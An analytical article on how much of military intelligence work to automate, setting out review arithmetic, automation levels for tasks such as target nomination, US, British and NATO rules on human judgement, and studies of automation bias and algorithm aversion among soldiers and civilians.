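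This simple version leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. Analysts in the illustration wrongly reject 5 per cent of the true alerts. If discarding a real find also loses an hour, the threshold for *p* rises from 6.25 to about 12 per cent, because each review of a correct output now carries a small risk of wrongly rejecting it. *C* also has to allow for later chances to catch an error. If the next day's images would expose half of the errors before they did any damage, the expected loss from an error is halved.

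Even when review is worth the time it takes, it can leave too many errors. If 5 per cent of a tool's outputs are wrong (*p*) and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors (*h*), 1 output in 100 is still wrong after review. That may be acceptable for map symbols, but among 1,000 strikes it would mean ten on the wrong targets. A unit therefore needs a limit on the error rate after review, *p* × (1 − *h*), as well as a rule for when to review. If it can't meet the limit, it should use the tool for less of the work.

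### When an error could kill

A mistaken strike does so much harm that no accuracy a unit could achieve would remove the need for review. In the illustration unit, assume that a thorough check of a proposed target takes two hours and catches 80 per cent of errors. Even if the harm from a mistaken strike were valued at only 10 million minutes of staff time, a little over two working lives, the check would be worth doing for a tool that was wrong once in 67,000 nominations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was lower than that, the unit would need about 200,000 trials without an error, and those trials would become obsolete if the enemy changed tactics.

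Many people will object to the calculation itself, because the people who would die in a mistaken strike have not agreed to exchange their safety for analysts' time and gain nothing from the minutes saved. Governments do put a value on preventing a death when they decide which roads to make safer, but they do it for citizens who use the roads and can vote them out. In practice, whoever chooses *C* can also get the answer they want, and a headquarters under pressure to produce targets has a reason to choose a low number.

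One reply is to leave out of the calculation any output that could lead directly to someone's death, and to require a person to examine the evidence for each one, whatever the tool's record. This answers the practical worry well, since nobody can use a month of good results to justify dropping the review. It answers the moral worry only partly, because the unit has a limited number of analysts, and when it decides how many of them check targets, it is still deciding how much risk strangers will bear.

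The fixed rule creates two difficulties of its own. Someone has to decide which outputs it covers, and a tired officer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds may satisfy it on paper. A unit can deal with the first by following each output to its last use. For the second, it can use part of the arithmetic without pricing a life. Say the unit has time for a second reviewer on only one of two nominations. If the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time on the first kind of target and 2 per cent on the second, a second look at the first will prevent five times as many errors. That comparison sets deaths against deaths, and minutes don't come into it. (Laws and military regulations may require more than either method does.)

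An experiment with pilots offers some support for leaving the last step to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots flew under manual control, partial automation and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, which fits the idea that people stay more alert when they have a real decision to make. But faster responses don't show that pilots would reject wrong targets, and the experiment's published summary gives no results on this.

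### Five intelligence tasks

Most of a unit's tasks fall between the map symbol and the strike in risk. The table gives a starting level of automation for five of them, based on three questions that determine *C*: whether anyone can undo an error, how much time the unit has, and who might catch the error later.

| Task | Can anyone undo an error? | Time available | Later checks | Starting level |
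|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map update, such as a new road | Yes, by correcting the map | Days | Patrols and newer images | Tool makes the change and tells an analyst, who checks a sample |
| Translation of intercepts | Usually, if the recording survives | Minutes to days | A linguist can replay the recording | Tool translates everything; a linguist checks any passage that a report relies on |
| Change detection, which compares images of one place over time | A false alert, yes; a missed change, often not | Hours | Only if someone looks at the place again | Tool highlights; it filters only where tests support that |
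| All-source judgement | Only until the commander acts on it | Hours to days | Other analysts, and events | Tool finds and summarises reports; an analyst judges |
| Target nomination | No, once the strike has happened | Minutes to days | Target vetting and the commander | Tool lists candidates with their evidence; a person examines each one |

A single task, such as translation, may need two levels of automation. A rough machine translation is good enough for a linguist to find which of 500 intercepts mention missiles, and a wrong word will seldom matter. But if the software drops a "not" from the one sentence a report relies on, the commander learns the opposite of what the speaker said. The unit can therefore let the software sort intercepts freely and have a linguist listen to any passage that a report quotes.

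All-source judgement is low in the table partly because its errors are hard to recognise. A map either shows a road correctly or doesn't, but an assessment that the enemy will "probably" attack can be well argued and still turn out wrong. The unit can't easily measure *p* for such assessments, or plant errors that everyone would agree are errors. If a tool only retrieves the evidence, an analyst can still explain the judgement when the commander asks.

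Later checks reduce the risk only if they use separate evidence. Target vetting, in which intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information behind a proposed target, adds little if the staff read the same machine summary that led to the nomination. The use of an output can also change after the unit has set its level of automation. If planners start to draw targets from a map that software updates by itself, an error in the map can lead to a mistaken strike, so the map then needs the stricter level.

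*Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) ranks military uses of AI by the consequences of trusting them too much or too little. Mayer, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, puts data analysis lowest, autonomous vehicles and weapons in the middle, and software that supports commanders' decisions highest. A tool can therefore be high-risk even at a low level of automation. Decision support leaves a person in charge, but bad advice to a headquarters can misdirect many units at once, whereas an autonomous drone's error affects one place. Mayer also argues that the risks accumulate, since commanders who rely on such advice are also relying on the sensors and data analysis beneath it.

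### Products that no person has checked

At the highest level of automation in intelligence work, software writes and sends out products by itself. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery, reportedly began in 2025 to circulate some products labeled as made without human hands. Such a label is honest and useful because readers can see that nobody has checked for errors, but they still don't know how many errors to expect.

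Some modest products can be left to the machine alone because reviewing them takes more time than it saves. Suppose the illustration unit's division wants a count of the aircraft on each of 200 airfields every morning. The counts follow a fixed format, and the next day's image will correct most mistakes. If 4 per cent of the counts are wrong and each wrong count wastes an hour, reviewing a count takes three minutes and saves less than two on average, so the unit should send the counts out unreviewed and check a sample. Readers should still know that about eight of the 200 counts are wrong each morning.

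Such a count can mislead when someone uses it for another purpose. An analyst may quote it in an assessment without the label, and the reader will assume that a person checked it. Two machine-made products may also seem to confirm each other when both come from the same image and the same detector. A unit can limit both problems by keeping with the number, wherever people copy it, the label, the tool's version and the image the tool used. It could also bar the use of unreviewed products as evidence for a strike.

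### Levels that rise and fall with workload

The levels described so far stay fixed until someone changes them, but workload varies by the hour. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected harms, including losses of efficiency and safety, to designers who set its type and level permanently. With adaptive automation, the system instead takes on more work when people are overloaded and returns work when they have time, which also keeps them in practice.

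Such a system needs a measure of load, a point at which it starts to help and a point at which it stops. The measure can be as simple as the number of alerts waiting for each analyst. Rauffet has worked on a more ambitious kind of system, in which his combined measure of mental workload triggers the assistance. He distinguishes a machine that works as a member of the team from one that coaches it. As an example of a coach, he studied an agent that monitors the dialogue between two fighter pilots to check whether they share an understanding.

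For most intelligence units, the backlog is an adequate measure of workload. The thresholds for raising and lowering the level of automation should be some distance apart, say 95 and 80 per cent utilisation, or the level will keep switching back and forth. Analysts must also know which level is in force. An analyst who believes the detector is only highlighting, when it has begun to filter, will assume the screen shows every tile.

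The greater danger is that a system designed to automate more as workload rises would cut back reviews during an attack. That is when workload peaks, targets are most numerous, mistakes are most serious, and tired reviewers catch the fewest errors.

A unit can avoid this by choosing in advance which tasks may change their level of automation. When the illustration unit receives five times its usual load, or 30,000 tiles in a day, review takes 100 hours and writing up the finds takes 43, but only 108 hours remain after meals and briefings. If software drafted the entries and analysts spent one minute correcting each instead of five minutes writing it, the writing would take under nine hours and the total would come to 109. The unit would absorb nearly all of the surge without shortening any reviews. Target nomination should never be among the tasks whose level of automation rises with the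 load.

### Speed, delay and the reasons to automate more

The strongest reason to automate more is that slow intelligence can be useless, especially against an enemy who automates. Convery argues that hypersonic missiles, which can strike targets hundreds of miles away within minutes of launch, will force commanders to decide faster than people can process the evidence. He thinks commanders and analysts both distrust conclusions that come without human context, and that analysts who insist on checking everything could become the "choke point" of the whole effort. He would build trust by first automating simple tasks that software already does accurately, then moving on to harder ones as results allow.

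Convery also notes that people make mistakes. An analyst who types a position into a database may swap two digits, an error that software can eliminate. A fair assessment therefore compares the tool's errors with the analysts' own. The unit in the illustration missed 18 objects a shift before it had a detector and 17 afterwards, so counting only the 17 would judge the tool unfairly.

Automation can cause losses when it fails, its rare errors are difficult to test for, and an enemy will study it. These are reasons for caution about automating decisions, but they are weaker reasons against automating the transport, sorting and translation of data, where much of the delay lies. In the 2020 army trial that took 20 seconds from detection to firing, a person still approved the shot. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, of the command that ran the trial, said the technology to remove the human existed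 but the army would not do so for decisions of life and death. Removing the person could have saved at most a few more seconds. But the person had only part of the 20 seconds to decide, which is too little time to examine much evidence.

The harm from delay belongs in the calculation as part of *r*. In the illustration unit's original search, the 67 alerts include 18 real launchers. If a launcher stays in place for another 40 minutes on average and leaves at an unpredictable moment, about 7 per cent of the launchers would leave during a three-minute review.

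| | Launchers struck | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Commander fires at every alert at once | 18 | 49 |
| An analyst reviews each alert first | 16 | 10 |

The review loses two launchers, one to delay and one to wrong rejection, and it prevents 39 mistaken strikes. The ten that remain are still far too many, so an image and a quick look can't justify an attack, however fast the enemy moves. If a second source, such as a radio intercept, exposed 80 per cent of the ten, two would remain, provided it didn't share the first source's weaknesses.

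A unit that has to move fast has good reason to automate its warnings more than its targeting. If a sensor detects a missile launch and software alerts the troops in the missile's path without waiting for an analyst, a false alarm sends them to a shelter for a few minutes, while waiting three minutes for a review could get them killed. Requiring a person to approve every warning, as for every strike, would therefore do harm.

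## What laws and military rules require of human judgement

A manager who has chosen a sensible level of automation still has to check whether the rules allow it. In the United States, the strictest rules on autonomy apply to weapons and mostly do not cover the software that intelligence analysts use. Analysts and planners who use such software are bound mainly by older rules on writing intelligence reports and checking targets, which were not written with AI in mind.

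### Directive 3000.09 and where it stops

The US military's main rule on autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or ban weapons that choose their own targets. Several Western militaries use similarly flexible terms, which RUSI describes as focusing on human judgement rather than strict control over every action.

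Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks as a group, but not every tank of a certain model. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons therefore falls between level 5 (approval) and level 6 (veto) of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

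Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The main exceptions are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by hitting incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, but their developers must test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Developers must also watch for changes that call for new tests.

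The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that intelligence staff would recognise, such as identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator and prioritising the selected ones. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore doesn't apply to the illustration unit's detector when it runs on an office server and marks launchers in pictures from an unarmed drone, but it would apply if the same detector, with the same accuracy, were loaded into a missile that searches for launchers.

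Maven's targeting functions are harder to place. The directive takes its meaning of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary, which includes equipment related to the weapon. A lawyer could argue that software which ranks targets and passes coordinates to a launcher is related equipment. Some members of Congress evidently don't think the present text goes that far. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have made the Pentagon extend its rules to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". (A committee's text binds nobody until Congress passes it and it becomes law.)

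CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would require testing and monitoring the software, but Maven might still be exempt from the senior review, because it would count as semi-autonomous as long as a person selected each target. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favours congressional oversight but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve.

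The text may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and a review every year after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest version to January 2023, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the one to use.

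### Standards for written intelligence

Analysts who use software to draft a report must still follow the rules for that report. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, binds the US intelligence agencies, including the military ones. It does not ban machine-written text or exempt it from the standards.

Suppose a language model in the illustration unit produces the sentence "The battery is in the eastern forest." An analyst applying the directive might change this to "The battery is likely in the eastern forest. Our confidence is low because this judgement rests on one intercept and a partly hidden vehicle." The first sentence of the revision gives a likelihood, and the second gives the analysts' confidence, which depends on the quality of their evidence and reasoning. Analysts are supposed to keep the two in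 separate sentences because readers confuse them.

A detector's score of 90 per cent reflects how closely a shape resembles the detector's training images. It is neither a likelihood that the battery is there nor a statement of confidence in that sense, and it does not account for how old the picture is or whether the enemy uses decoys.

The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. A model's summary isn't itself a source, so if it draws on four reports that all repeat one agent's claim, the analyst has to find this out and tell the reader. Analysts must also separate information from assumptions and judgements. Language models tend to mix the three in equally confident prose, so someone has to read the original passages to tell them apart.

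The standards also require analysts to explain why a judgement has changed since the last report. If a supplier replaces the model and the new one rates the forest "unlikely" on the same evidence, the analyst cannot cite an event that explains the change. The unit therefore needs a record of which model produced each draft. It also needs to know which country's scale the model used, since British analysts use "likely" for 55 to 75 per cent, a slightly narrower range than the American one.

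These standards suit a finished assessment much better than a map symbol or a row of coordinates. A target list can therefore pass through several tools without anyone writing down how good its sources are, even though an error in it could do more harm than one in a report.

### The American changes of 2026

The United States also briefly had rules for AI in intelligence work itself. The framework accompanying President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning to the reader. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

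NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. If so, each agency can now choose whether to label products made without human hands, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency does, unless a later rule restores the requirement.

The White House gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex, and 120 days to propose standard test methods. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for obeying the law and protecting civil liberties. The public text forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. But it does not require agencies to attach a warning to analysis that rests solely on AI output, or to have a person review an AI system's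 conclusions.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. That is a little harsh, since what the memorandum says about testing goes beyond slogans. But its instructions for speeding up adoption are much more specific than its limits. The classified annex may contain stricter limits, but outsiders can't check.

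The memorandum also leaves less room for limits set by suppliers, because agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about such a limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. The report adds that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model in such weapons. A unit that relied on its supplier's terms of use as a safeguard could lose that safeguard when the contract changed.

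Pentagon teams don't always follow the guidance that remains. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October. Four of the ten said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it entered service. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February.

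Ten projects are too few to tell how common these gaps are, and some were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said was not "a department instruction". Directive 3000.09 makes a related set of ethical principles a requirement for weapons, but not for an analyst's search tool.

### British and NATO rules

Britain's rules cover more office software. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout the ministry's work. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. Each main part of the ministry also has a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. A 2022 policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

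In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024.

| | US Directive 3000.09 | British rules | NATO principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover software that only informs a decision? | Generally not | Yes | Yes |
| What people must contribute | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force | "Context-appropriate" involvement in weapons; a risk assessment for other AI | Appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility |
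| Force | Binding within the department | Binding within the ministry | Political commitment by members |

A British version of the unit in the illustration would have to assess its detector's risks before letting it filter tiles. Directive 3000.09 would not require an American unit to complete a review before starting, though other rules on buying and testing software might apply. None of these texts sets a minimum review time or catch rate.

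### Approval, vetting and the duty to verify

American targeting doctrine separates approving a target from checking the intelligence behind it. Someone with the necessary authority must approve every planned strike. In target vetting, intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information about what the target is and where it is. A command can ask national agencies to take part, which adds reviewers who were not involved in proposing the target. Vetting is optional under the doctrine, so a target can receive every required approval without an independent analyst examining the evidence. This is why it matters whether anyone vetted the school in Minab.

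A command that skips vetting still has to use current information. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the military's main targeting manual, Joint Publication 3-60, requires officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an old database label. Military lawyers also review targets at each level of command. But a lawyer who applies the right method to an outdated record will probably still reach the wrong answer, because the building has changed since the record was made.

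The law of armed conflict imposes a broader duty, whatever software a force uses. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Just Security treats the duty as customary law, which also binds countries that haven't joined the treaty. When in doubt about a place civilians normally use, such as a school, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

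How much checking is "feasible" depends on the time, resources and conditions. In the illustration, a thorough check of a target takes two hours, which may be too long if a launcher is about to fire. But checking 50 buildings that have been on a target list for months would take 100 hours of work, which the unit's twelve analysts could finish in less than one shift, so a commander could hardly claim that it was not feasible.

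Automation can therefore raise the legal standard in practice. If software can compare every record on the list with last week's images in an afternoon, a strike based on ten-year-old images is harder to excuse. Lack of time is a convincing defence when the enemy sets the pace of the campaign, but much less so when the attacker chose the date and the targets are fixed buildings.

The duty to verify that a target is military falls on the people who plan and decide on an attack, and they depend on analysts to tell them what a tool could not detect. An attacker can breach this duty even if everyone involved honestly believed the target was military. Under American practice, a reasonable, good-faith belief can make an attack lawful even if the belief was mistaken, so a court or investigator would look at how people formed it. Pointing to the system's flag would be a weak justification if a recent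 image was available and nobody opened it.

Criminal liability is narrower. According to Just Security, a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so a careless database error would not qualify. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, even when it is only negligent. That offence applies only to uniformed personnel, not to a civilian analyst or the engineer who built the tool.

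### International texts on automation bias

Two international texts deal directly with automation bias, which means following a tool's wrong output or failing to act because the tool raised no alert. The first is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Endorsing states agree that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is relevant to intelligence units because it covers decision support as well as weapons. It is not legally binding.

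The second text comes from UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Kahn and colleagues quote a draft of May 2025 that would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This demands more than training, because a state would have to find out whether the bias was occurring. Because the draft concerns weapons, it would not clearly cover a tool that only gives a commander a list.

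The draft isn't binding either. The group behind it works by consensus, so a single country can block agreement. The group's mandate was to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Even if governments turn the text into a treaty, it will bind only the states that ratify it. In the meantime, a unit could adopt the draft's wording as its own rule and use planted errors to detect the bias.

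## Matching trust to the tool's accuracy

The draft UN text on autonomous weapons asks states to look for automation bias, but the opposite error, algorithm aversion, can also kill people. It means rejecting a tool's correct output in favour of one's own judgement. A unit that keeps warning its analysts about automation bias may make them more prone to algorithm aversion.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An analyst makes an error of commission by confirming a tractor as a launcher because the detector flagged it, and an error of omission by overlooking a real launcher because the detector raised no alert. The experiments on military users described below measured only errors of commission, if they measured either kind.

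### What calibrated trust means

John Lee and Katrina See gave the standard account of trust calibration in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. When trust is too high or too low, people rely on a tool where it fails or ignore it where it works.

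Lee and See added that trust should vary with conditions. The illustration unit's detector finds 90 per cent of objects on average, but 96 per cent on open ground and 60 per cent under nets. An analyst who expects 90 per cent everywhere trusts the detector slightly too little on open ground and far too much when objects are under nets.

Simple arithmetic shows how far an analyst should defer when the two disagree. Suppose the question is whether a shape is a real launcher or a decoy. A classifier is right with probability *t*, the analyst is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the classifier is the one in the right is

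*t*(1 − *a*) / [*t*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *t*)]

The accuracies below are invented.

| Conditions | Classifier right | Analyst right | Classifier right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 95% | 85% | 77% |
| Under nets | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| Classifier no better than a coin | 50% | 75% | 25% |

The analyst should usually believe the classifier on open ground but stick with their own first answer under camouflage nets, even though the classifier is right more often than not there. Making this distinction requires test results for each condition, which is another reason to sort a tool's results by terrain and weather.

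The formula helps an analyst decide what to believe, not what to do. A 77 per cent chance that an object is a launcher may justify sending a drone for another look, but firing on that basis would be reckless. Agreement between the analyst and the classifier can also mislead, because a good decoy may fool both and leave no disagreement to alert anyone to the error.

### USS Vincennes and the Patriot crews

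On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

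The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a code that airliners use. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, they had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. The investigators found no fault in the system. They thought the crew expected an attack and had unconsciously interpreted the data to fit.

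The crew had correct readings but misread or misreported them, so they may never have considered and rejected a correct conclusion. Telling them to trust the computer more would have helped only if someone had looked at the readings again. A display that simply showed "climbing" might have helped more.

In the Patriot accidents of 2003, by contrast, crews acted on the system's false reports of missiles. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, so the crew believed their battery was under attack. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile.

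According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The summary also found faults that no crew could have corrected in that minute: the system's rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) likewise describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that defaulted to automatic settings.

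The Patriot crews did what their instructors had taught them, so "bias" is a slightly unfair word for their behaviour. Kahn and colleagues argue that when an organisation's standing procedures instruct soldiers to rely on a tool more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the operator's psychology. A unit that finds its analysts confirming every alert should check its own instructions and deadlines before it sends anyone on a training course.

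### Trust and knowledge of AI in nine countries

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested how the general public uses military advice from a machine. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wingtips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

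In most rounds, the participants gave an answer and then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which they could follow or ignore. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the conditions or as still being tested and trained. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

They also scored each person's familiarity, knowledge and experience with AI. The table shows the modelled chance that people changed their answer after advice from an AI.

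| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. On this interpretation, people with no background in AI distrust it, beginners trust it too much, and those who know most have a better sense of its limits.

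The figures are weaker evidence for that reading than they seem, because they count changed answers rather than errors. Someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the tool well. The combined peak is also only five points above the starting level, and few people were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

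An appendix comes closer to measuring errors. Among people who had done badly in practice, it compares changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one. About 50 per cent of these changes were corrections at the lowest levels of AI background, no better than chance, compared with nearly 70 per cent at the highest levels. This suggests that the people who knew most about AI had become more selective as well as more reluctant to change their minds, though the comparison covers only part of the sample.

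Participants' confidence in their own skill also mattered. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. This is sensible, since a person who is usually right has less to gain from advice.

### The West Point experiment

Three years later, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had been to university. The error analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

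| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and last rates differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 per cent is 20 errors out of all 516 trials, but in about half of those the advice was right, so nobody could make this error. If the advice was wrong in 258 trials, 20 errors come to just under 8 per cent. The bottom row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It is more useful to a unit because it estimates how often people will follow a tool when it is wrong. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4 to 12 per cent for cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for civilians, do not overlap.

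The rejection of correct advice is harder to interpret. The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals match the number of all easy AI trials. The 229 trials therefore probably include many in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change. If cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were in practice, roughly 200 of the 229 would be such trials. The near-identical rates of 44 and 45 per cent are therefore weak evidence that the groups were equally averse to AI. Kahn and colleagues also warn that a person may keep an answer out of ordinary confidence in it.

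The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, the civilians scored 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers, hardly better than guessing. Some may have paid little attention because the survey gave them no reason to care. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, and 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey. ChatGPT's release and three years of public argument about AI took place between the two surveys. The researchers think this hardly matters, because recognising aeroplanes requires no knowledge of technology, but trust in advice from an AI could well have changed.

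Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot establish what caused the gap between the cadets and the civilians. Military education is one possible explanation, because cadets study AI and its responsible use, and they were more doubtful than the civilians that AI is more accurate than people. But in the statistical model, neither a person's background in AI nor their attitude towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Selection, general military training, or taking the test more seriously could also explain the gap.

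The advice in the test was right about half the time, which affects what "calibrated" can mean there. It was no better than a coin toss, so anyone with some skill would have done best to ignore it, but participants had no way of knowing this. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested. That was a reasonable response to the description, but the description had nothing to do with accuracy, so deferring to the adviser did not help them.

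### When the decision is a strike

Misidentifying an aeroplane in a survey harms no one, and people may behave differently when they imagine that their choice will kill someone. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and the political scientists Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a close replica of a real AI targeting system to study 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in August in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in two experiments.

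*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, although legal and ethical writers on the subject often assume that people will approve whatever a machine recommends without scrutiny.

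This is important counter-evidence, and its large military sample makes it hard to dismiss. But a lower approval rate for AI than for human advice doesn't show that people trusted the AI too little, because they may have trusted both too much. To measure calibration, researchers have to know which recommendations were wrong and count how many of the wrong ones people approved. The published summaries compare approval rates by source of advice, not between good and bad targets.

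The setting was also artificial. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. An officer who has approved 40 sound recommendations since midnight may be less suspicious of the next one. Shereshevsky calls the project a single study with clear limitations and wants more research into when reliance on AI rises and falls.

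In an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, participants had to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. In some scenes, vision AI software tracked objects on the screen and labelled them as, say, a person or a vehicle. The labels had no significant effect on participants' choices, at least in simple situations where they felt sure of what they could see for themselves. The researchers conclude that both the alarm about such tools and the hope that they will make soldiers more ethical may be premature.

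A finding of no significant effect can mean that an experiment was too small or too easy to reveal one. But an article from the Australian Army Research Centre draws from such simulations the useful lesson that people may sometimes give a tool's data no weight, although most researchers assume they will give it at least some. A viewer who sees the label "vehicle" on an obvious vehicle has no reason to think about the tool.

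### Chatbots and the order of thinking

Research on chatbots gives more cause for worry. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave more than a thousand people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to get some of the puzzles wrong. People with the chatbot did better than people without it when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting the chatbot's answers uncritically.

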